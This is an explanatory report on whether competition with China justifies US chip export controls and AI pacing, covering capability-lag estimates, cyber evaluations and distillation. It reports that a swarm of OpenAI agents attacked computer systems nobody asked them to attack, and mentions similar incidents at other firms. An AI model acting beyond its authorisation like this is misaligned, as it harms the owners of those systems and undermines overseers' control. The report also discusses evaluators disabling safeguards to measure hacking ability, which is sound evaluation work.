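# Does competition with China justify restraint and chip export controls for frontier AI developers?

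## What does the competition argument claim?

The competition argument is the claim that a rival country's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) should determine how strict domestic safety rules are and who may buy advanced computer chips. In the United States, politicians and AI companies use it to defend three policies. Some want fewer rules at home so that American companies can move faster. Others want to keep advanced chips away from the rival. Still others want American companies to slow down for the sake of safety, which they think the country can risk only while it has a protected lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the same story about a race with China appeared in industry lobbying for export controls, military partnerships and reduced regulation.

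Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their scarcest input is compute, the chips and computing time needed to train models and run them for users. Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer of these chips. Export controls forbid sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces the controls on chips.

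Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse a dangerous request or cut off a customer. But once the parameters are public, a user can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

Much of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, eventually without human help. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from a research firm that follows China's economy, treats it as a spectrum. At one end, developers have used AI for years to write code and tune how chips run. At the other, models would build their successors unaided, which is not yet possible but may be near. A lead of a few months could become permanent if reaching that last stage first gives a decisive advantage, but it would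 stay a few months if the effects arrive gradually. Rhodium Group considers this the fundamental disagreement between those who want tighter chip controls and those who do not.

In practice the competition argument is about China, although advocates often speak of "authoritarian states" in general and the law is general too. The newest chip rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or in any country under a US arms embargo, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the fullest statement of the case for tighter controls, explains that the focus is on China because it is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories pursuing the frontier. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is critical of the race framing, agrees that companies in these two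 countries are far ahead of everyone else.

BIS imposed the first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came near the best American models on some tests, and people on both sides of the debate took it as proof of their view. In July 2026 another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which was also open-weight and close to the frontier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. On 15 November, BIS (2026) released a rule against remote access, which means renting computing power in another country's data centre without receiving the chips. The rule took effect four days later. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November.

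### The five premises

All three policies assume that China is close behind. In May 2026 Anthropic put the best American models "at least several months" ahead and called the estimate uncertain. Chinese state media portray China as even closer. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites a gap of just 2.7 percent in overall performance from Stanford University's AI Index. Their agreement that the gap is small is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic is asking for tighter controls and Beijing would like the controls to look futile. The argument also requires a gap that is neither too large nor too small, since a rival ten years behind would put no pressure on American rules and one already level would leave no lead to protect. The relevant measure is the capability lag, the number of months between a frontier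 model's release and the release of a rival model that matches it on a given test.

The argument also needs the premise that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Amodei writes that it would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*), and he gives two reasons. First, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could lose control of their own systems, a risk that he says American companies are carefully preventing. Second, if the systems did stay under control, the party could use them to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic also warns of repression within China, because powerful AI could remove the need for human enforcers, on whom surveillance and censorship have always depended.

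The claims about military and political dangers are easier to defend than the claim about control. In the same essay, Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and he reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. His account does not show that American developers reliably prevent the loss of control he fears from Chinese ones. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what kind of lead matters. One country may have the best model on a benchmark while the other has more AI running in its factories and vehicles. A specific gap creates a danger only if it is too large and lasting for the other side to counter.

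The argument also assumes that American policy can change the size of the lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The reasoning is that a developer with more compute can run more experiments and so find more improvements in its training methods, and that this advantage compounds as models take over more of the research. Anthropic attributes China's closeness to chips obtained by smuggling or remote access, and to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *2028* argues that the United States may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stops both.

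Rhodium Group has quantified the first step of this reasoning. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, which is a version of this report's compute ratio. In its scenario of strict enforcement, with export licences for a mid-tier Nvidia chip also withdrawn, the ratio doubles in 2027 from 6 to 12. By 2030 it could be anywhere from 5 to 17, depending mostly on how many chips China makes itself. Even a reliable forecast of the ratio could not be converted directly into months of lead.

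A lead is also worth having only for its benefits, which are of two kinds. One is security, through better cyber defences, military deterrence and a stronger position in negotiations. The other is safety, because a developer with no close rival can take time over testing. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, Amodei worried that if the two countries were level, there would be "basically nothing preventing both sides" from pushing ahead. Anthropic similarly argues that a close race would put pressure on companies to release models without prudent checks and make governments hesitate to regulate them.

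Each month of lead that American developers use for slower, more careful work shrinks their remaining lead over China by a month.

The last premise is that the drawbacks are acceptable, and these differ so much between policies that it is really three premises. Looser rules mean weaker checks on American models. Chip controls mean lost sales, possible Chinese retaliation and a stronger reason for China to build its own industry. Slowing down means giving up some speed and revenue, in addition to the drawbacks of the controls. Rhodium Group observes that each camp plays down the drawbacks of the policy it prefers. Americans who argue for a large lead seldom mention the risk that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were about to gain a permanent lead. Bauschard points to a 2025 warning of this risk by FP Analytics, the research arm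 of the magazine Foreign Policy.

### Three policies from one starting point

Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, argued against domestic limits on 15 September 2026, telling reporters that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China, with serious consequences for national security. According to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he added that AI companies can regulate themselves and do not need the government to tell them to slow down. But he also said that independent auditors and transparency were needed, so his position stops short of full deregulation. The investor Marc Andreessen came closer to that position in an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted by Transformer, in which he called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI.

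Johnson's distinction between a moratorium and an audit affects how widely the competition argument applies. An indefinite moratorium would eventually use up any lead, but an audit might take only a few weeks. Someone who opposes the audit on competitive grounds has to show that the lead is too small to allow for that delay.

Anthropic argues for the second policy, export controls. In *2028*, it asks Washington to act against smuggling and remote access, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and punish distillation. The argument assumes that policy can change the lead, and specifically that controls slow China by more than they spur it to replace American suppliers. Anthropic argues that Beijing was investing heavily in its chip industry years before the controls existed and still cannot make enough advanced chips. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome. Stan (2026), in *Beijing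 calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, one of the researchers whom the Global Times gathered to respond to Amodei, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

The third policy, pacing, is Amodei's own, and he pairs it with the second. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". By Bauschard's account, Amodei holds that democracies can safely slow down only by the amount of their lead.

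That limit is tight given Anthropic's figures. Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment work, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A lead of several months is too short for that. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to lock in would be just about enough, but none of the lead would be left for security. So unless China also agrees to slow down, pacing depends on the controls working soon.

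| Premise | Loosen rules at home | Deny chips | Slow down behind a protected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is close behind | Yes, so close that domestic rules could cost the lead | Yes, partly thanks to American chips and models | Yes, but far enough back to leave time to spend |
| A Chinese lead would be dangerous | Yes | Yes | Yes, and so would an uncontrolled American system |
| US policy can change the lead | Domestic rules shrink it | Export controls widen it | Both |
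| The lead can buy safety or security | Mainly security | Security, and some room for safety | Mainly safety |
| The cost is acceptable | Weaker checks on American models | Lost sales, retaliation, Chinese self-reliance | Slower progress, plus the cost of controls |

One programme can include both looser rules and tighter export controls, but if the controls produced a lead of a year or more, the claim that safety testing would let China win the race would be much weaker. Looser rules and pacing cannot be combined for the same activity, because looser rules are meant to preserve the whole lead and pacing would use part of it. Pacing and export controls are more compatible, but they conflict at the stage where Amodei wants China's cooperation. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang, also quoted by Stan, objected that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China while calling for restrictions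 meant to hold China back.

Others accept much of the starting point but reject the conclusion. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China is likely to be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to signal seriousness before negotiating. He would have the United States resume only if talks failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

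Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also says he wants America to lead, but he argues against tighter controls. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) describes his written remarks to Congress on 1 December 2026. In them, he argued that banning all chip sales to China would push the country to build up its own industry, and that America is stronger when its companies compete there. He accepts some limits for national security. His argument still assumes that policy can change the lead, but he thinks sales keep China dependent while bans would end that dependence. Nvidia stands to gain a great deal if he is right, since Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) reported that he stepped down on 12 November over a personal scandal and that the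 board restored him eleven days later.

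## How far behind the frontier are Chinese AI models?

In most tests from 2026, the best Chinese models did about as well as American models that were four to eight months older. The measured gap depends on the skill tested, the dates a tester counts from and which models outsiders could test. The gap is also weak evidence on whether a Chinese developer could take the lead, because some of China's progress may come from copying American models.

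### Measuring the lag in hacking ability

Testers measure a capability lag by giving the same tasks to models from both sides, finding the leading side's model that the rival's newest model matches, and counting the months between their releases. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this for hacking skills in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service.

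GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Each short task tests one skill, such as finding a software flaw or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest eight normally require someone with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched the February models at all four levels of difficulty, so the short lag did not come only from easy tasks that every recent model can solve.

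UK AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks without human help. The best known of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to break completely, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier in hacking, so V4-Pro's lag must have been more than seven months.

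GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until about step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. Although the simulated attacks are closer to what a real attacker would have to do, UK AISI treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them.

UK AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, based on both sets of results. The lag had been 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. The estimate covers only hacking, and UK AISI warns against applying it to other skills.

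A lag calculated this way shows how long ago the leading models had similar abilities, so the four months compare GLM-5.2 with the models of February 2026. In April, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen. It was still unknown how long a Chinese developer would need to match them, and UK AISI was careful not to predict it.

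### Kimi K3 and its successor

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later, UK AISI published a joint test of the model with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its counterpart in the US Commerce Department. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that K3 was well below the newest American models and somewhat better than GLM-5.2.

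The main evidence was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The model first has to reach the faulty code and make it crash, then read and write the computer's memory at will, and finally run any code on the target. K3 scored 32.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 did not reach the last stage for any of the 41 flaws, while the American models reached it for an average of 20.

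In "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had stopped at step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven.

These results need some caution because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the tests that the two institutes could run. Their overall rating of its hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone, which covers a single browser engine, a narrow sample of the world's software. The other models' ratings draw on many more tasks. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the 76.2 percent is more than an ordinary customer could get out of them. They did not name the American models, so outsiders cannot use release dates to work out how long K3 lags behind them.

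A model can score less than half as high as the leaders and still be only a few months behind them if the leaders have just improved sharply. A model that matched the best of February would have looked close to the frontier in March and far behind it in May.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its parameters in November. On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model had matched Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. The lag was four months between the two releases, or five months if measured to the publication of Kimi's parameters. UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

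*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the simplest of the new networks in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version, where Mythos 5 came close but failed. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be luck, so it is safest to call the result a tie. Neither model broke into the most difficult network, which two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had already breached. No one was actively defending the networks, so the tests cannot show that any of these models would get past a well-run security team.

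Moonshot had therefore caught up with the June frontier, but by then the frontier had advanced again. The July and December tests used different tasks, so they do not show how much Moonshot's models improved in three months. But K3's failure on all 41 flaws clearly did not mean that Chinese developers could no longer improve their models' hacking.

### Estimates across many skills

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5, which scores 150, and GPT-5.5, which scores about 158.

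Epoch AI's published figure, in months, is the average of a lag it calculates for each day in the period. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as "not significantly better." Every score has a margin of error, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamplings of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. If Epoch AI required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

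The measured lag also depends on where the count starts. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, just above GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Counting from GPT-5's release gives a lag of eight months. Epoch AI instead starts counting when the frontier moves past the Chinese model's score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did that with a score of 153.5 in November 2025, five months before K2.6 came out. Both figures are correct, so people can choose the one that makes China look closer or further behind.

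Epoch AI found in an earlier analysis that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The lag ranged from four months to 14 months, and was longest for GPT-4, which a Chinese model first passed in May 2024. By December 2025, when the data end, no Chinese model had overtaken OpenAI's o3, released in April of that year.

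Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the frontier by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and that Chinese models trailed it by an average of seven months over nearly the same years. The two estimates used different matching rules. American companies such as Meta had also published open-weight models, so an open model could be near the frontier without being Chinese. People often treat the two gaps as the same, and Epoch AI notes that they are similar, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed.

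Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of 4.4 months, using data up to 1 September 2026 from METR, a nonprofit that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The estimate is close to Epoch AI's, so Mozilla's interest in the result is less of a concern.

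Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, estimates a longer lag. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview from the end of July 2026, he said that China was using every means available to stay six to eight months behind. He thought the joint test of Kimi K3 indicated a lag closer to six months in hacking. His range is an expert's judgment rather than a published calculation, and he argues for cutting China off from American computing power.

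Ahmed (2026) gives the longest of the recent figures. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, he warned in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. His figure describes where Chinese developers could end up, so it does not contradict a test that finds them four months behind today.

| Source | Lag | Basis | Comparison |
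|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Short hacking tasks and simulated attacks | Chinese open-weight and American closed models |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | 4 months between releases | Three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule | Index of many benchmarks | Open-weight and closed models |
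| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Index of many benchmarks | Chinese and American models |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Length of tasks | Open-weight and closed models |
| McGuire, in CFR, July 2026 | 6 to 8 months | Expert judgment | Chinese and American models |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Up to 9 months | Warning about the future | Chinese models and their competitors |

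### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they measure the lag at different times. The lag is shortest on the day a Chinese developer releases a new model, then grows by a day every day until the next release. UK AISI measures from one release to another, so it captures the lag near its shortest. Epoch AI averages over all days, including the long waits between Chinese releases. Given the same models and the same matching rule, Epoch AI's figure should be higher.

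The choice of tasks matters more. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6-Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. These results alone would suggest that K3 was roughly level with OpenAI's model and a little behind Anthropic's best. A week later, the government testers found it far behind at writing exploits. K3 may really have been better at the tasks Moonshot tested than at writing exploits, but a company also has good reason to publish the tests on which its model does well.

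Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than their public scores suggest on private tests, which developers cannot see in advance. If so, public benchmarks make the lag look shorter than it is. Unreleased models have the same effect, because Epoch AI can rate only models with enough public results, and the leading American companies sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons. For example, a Chinese model released in October may match an American model released in June that the company had already been running internally for some time.

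One bias makes the gap look larger than it is. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and it thinks its results slightly underestimate them. A determined user could get more from a model by adapting it and improving the software around it. But the improvement would have to be large to outweigh the effects of both tuning and unreleased models, so the gap between the best systems in each country is probably longer than the four months that several of these estimates give.

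Percentages are harder to interpret than months. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, calculated that the performance gap fell from 9 percent in May 2026 to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The Stanford figure of 2.7 percent that the Global Times cited dates from April, when Caixin Global (2026) reported it. In October, the state-run newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and called that the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure had been lower six months earlier.

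These numbers come from different scales, and none converts directly into time. Two models that solve nearly all of a test will score within a few percent of each other, even if one is a year older. On a test that only the newest models can handle, a few months of progress can double the score. Bloomberg Intelligence put China 6 percent behind in the same summer that K3 scored less than half the American average on ExploitBench.

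Rankings have a similar weakness, because beating one frontier model is much easier than matching the best one, and the best one keeps changing. When K3.1 Pro appeared in October, it placed above GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had needed only 93 days to reach the level of an American closed model on another index, but that by 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), whereas GPT-5.5 Pro had scored about 159 in the data behind the four-month estimate.

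The longer record does not show steady convergence either. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, cited outside data that put open models four to eight months behind, after the gap had narrowed for two years. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model to date when CAISI tested it in November 2025, but it was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1, especially in hacking and mathematics. Chinese developers gained ground in hacking during the first half of 2026, and the gap has stayed roughly the same since.

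Chinese models can be much cheaper to use. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised rates, a full-length attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For many uses, a slightly less advanced model at a fraction of the price is the better choice. But some Chinese models are less affordable. McGuire points out that Moonshot charges more for K3 than Anthropic and OpenAI charge for some versions of their flagship models, and that K3 is too large to run on an ordinary computer.

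### Distillation

American companies and officials say that China stays this close partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer normally trains a model first on an enormous amount of text, then on worked examples and on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing a program that has to pass a test. Good examples are expensive to produce, and finding out which ones help takes many experiments. Distillation lets a follower skip much of the work in the second stage.

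The follower first collects a large set of prompts, for instance programming problems or office tasks. It sends them to the stronger model, usually through the same paid service that ordinary customers use, and saves the answers. It can then throw out the bad ones, such as code that does not run. Finally, it trains its own model on the pairs of prompts and answers. If x is a prompt and the saved answer consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the follower's model to increase

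log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the follower's model gives to each token after seeing the prompt and the tokens before it. In plain words, the model becomes more likely to write what the stronger model wrote. The follower never sees the stronger model's parameters or the data that shaped it.

McGuire says that a distillation campaign sends hundreds of thousands or millions of queries and recovers a significant part of a very expensive process at almost no cost. The follower still has to do the rest of the training with its own chips. Distillation is an ordinary technique that American frontier developers all use to make small models from their own large ones. They object when a competitor uses it on their models, which their terms of service forbid.

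According to McGuire, the three leading American developers and the White House have all accused Chinese companies of distillation on a massive scale. The White House said that Moonshot used banned chips in Thailand to train K3 on data it had taken illicitly from American laboratories. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, called the practice "IP theft". The three American developers compete with Moonshot for customers.

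McGuire offers two pieces of evidence about K3. It often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude when users ask, and its language resembles that of Claude Fable. The self-identification is weak evidence on its own, and McGuire's source for it is a discussion on the internet forum Hacker News. K3 could have learned the name by training on the many Claude conversations that people have posted online, even if no one at Moonshot ever queried Claude. A close resemblance to one particular recent model is harder to explain as an accident, but it does not show how many answers Moonshot collected or how it got them.

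A developer's own records could show more. If thousands of accounts under false names send similar prompts day and night, and the payments lead back to a rival, that would be good evidence of deliberate copying, but not of how much the copying helped. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the copied answers and comparing the results. Only the Chinese developer could run that experiment, and it has no reason to publish the outcome.

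K3 does well on coding benchmarks but failed on all 41 browser flaws, which is compatible with copying. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation may explain why K3 did so badly at writing exploits. The public versions of the American models have safeguards against requests for exploits, so a company that copied from them would collect few complete ones.

K3.1 Pro fits this explanation less well. Three months later it matched Mythos 5 in simulated cyberattacks, even though Anthropic restricts access to Mythos and blocks dangerous requests. Moonshot could have copied general programming and planning skills from other models, and these probably carry over to hacking. Even so, the result suggests that Moonshot can build abilities with few direct examples to imitate.

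### What a follower could do alone

A company that relies on distillation cannot get ahead, because it has to wait until the stronger model is available, then collect its answers, train on them and release the result, which probably takes a few months. The lag in hacking ability that UK AISI found in July and again in December is about what one would expect from distillation, but also from capable researchers who read the same papers as everyone else and have fewer chips. A steady lag therefore doesn't show how much China depends on distillation.

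The size of the gap matters most for decisions about pacing. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the important figure is the gap that would exist if American developers slowed down. They distinguish progress that Chinese developers make with their own chips, talent and data from progress that depends on the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and Chinese researchers' use of American models. They want to start with distillation because its influence is plausibly large and it seems comparatively easy to stop.

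Suppose American developers are six months ahead and pause for four months. If Chinese progress does not depend on new American models, the lead shrinks to two months. If half of it does, Chinese developers make only two months' worth of progress during the pause, and the lead shrinks to four. Losing a month of lead for each month of caution is therefore the worst case, as long as China does not speed up in response. The real share is unknown, and if it is much lower than half, a government that planned on half would lose its lead much sooner than it expected.

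A follower might also become less dependent over time, because once it has copied a strong model, it can use the copy to write training examples and help with research. But McGuire argues that China has so far become more reliant on American technology just to keep its position, mostly because newer models need more computing power than Chinese chips can supply.

The source of a model's abilities makes no difference to the danger of misuse. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which Zhipu AI's GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. A criminal can do this equally well with a copied model. The lag is the time defenders have to prepare, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

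## What does China want from AI, and how dangerous would a Chinese lead be?

Beijing's published plans are mostly about using AI in factories, services and government offices. Some scholars doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. A Chinese lead could still be dangerous, because the state already uses AI for surveillance and censorship and buys commercial models for its armed forces. But nobody has shown that an advantage of a few months would bring military dominance. Much of the evidence cited for the danger concerns poorly safeguarded models, which are a threat whichever country is ahead.

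### What Beijing wants

The State Council, China's cabinet, launched its "AI+" initiative in 2025 to spread AI through the economy and the government. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, makes the initiative a priority and lists AI first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion energy.

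American developers usually describe their goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or beat people at every mental task. The Chinese term "general AI" sounds the same but has a more practical meaning. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, explains that the term refers to systems with broad abilities that serve development goals, such as higher manufacturing productivity. The paper adds that the priority is to adapt models to particular industries.

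Some scholars, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, dispute that China is racing to build superintelligence. If they are right, the competition argument is much less urgent. A government that mainly wants more productive factories has less reason to risk everything to reach recursive self-improvement first, and can get most of what it wants from models slightly behind the frontier.

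Their doubts fit the government's plans better than the companies' ambitions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post reviewing recent Chinese statements, reports that Zhipu AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese companies seem to jacquesthibs to have begun taking AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. Such views can change quickly, and a company could build a model that improves itself without making superintelligence its goal.

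Xi Jinping's words are consistent with both readings. In his Senate testimony for Anthropic, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) quotes Xi telling the Politburo in April 2025 that China should "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative in AI". Chhabra takes this as evidence that the party intends to catch up with the United States and surpass it. But the leader of a country that depends on foreign chips and fears losing them might well say the same.

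### The case that a Chinese lead would be dangerous

The evidence is strongest on repression inside China. In Xinjiang, state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring, and Anthropic argues that Chinese exports of such technology have helped other autocrats stifle dissent. Remler explains that Chinese rules from 2022 and 2023 require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and refuse to produce anything that "subverts state power", and require developers to give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that three DeepSeek models tested in 2025 repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did.

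China did all of this without leading in AI. Anthropic forecasts that frontier models will make surveillance cheaper and far more pervasive, which is plausible, since a language model can already do part of a censor's job. But a model six months behind the frontier could do nearly as much of it as the best one. To monitor the messages of 1.4 billion people, the number of chips available to run the model probably matters more than how it ranks against others. Fear of automated repression is therefore a better argument for limiting China's compute than for having the best model.

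Anthropic says the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is already buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support hacking. These purchases are documented, but how much they will help the PLA is still a forecast. Since 2017, China has had a national strategy of "military-civil fusion" so that its armed forces benefit from civilian technology, and a law passed that year requires every organisation and citizen to assist intelligence work. Remler concludes that no Chinese company can refuse when the party asks.

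A military that buys an AI model still has much to do before it has a working weapon. Anthropic expects that China could field a new capability, such as one for autonomous targeting, "in weeks, not years". Remler, who is no less worried about the PLA, acknowledges that practical obstacles slow its adoption of civilian technology. China also isn't alone in seeking military uses for civilian AI. In the same testimony, Chhabra urged Washington to bring the best work of every American frontier developer into the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. The objection is to what Beijing might do with military AI, above all against Taiwan.

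The third part of the case concerns software vulnerabilities. An attacker who finds a flaw before the software's maker does can use it until someone else notices. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a system that finds such flaws and chains them together. It says the party could have used that system to get further into critical American infrastructure.

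In hacking, at least, there is good evidence that a lead of even a few months can be very valuable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Anthropic judged that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, also had strong cyber capabilities. A hostile intelligence service with the same head start could have found many of the same flaws and kept them secret.

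An American lead alarms Beijing for the same reason. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote, after Mythos Preview appeared, that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had a Gatling gun.

### A lead in what?

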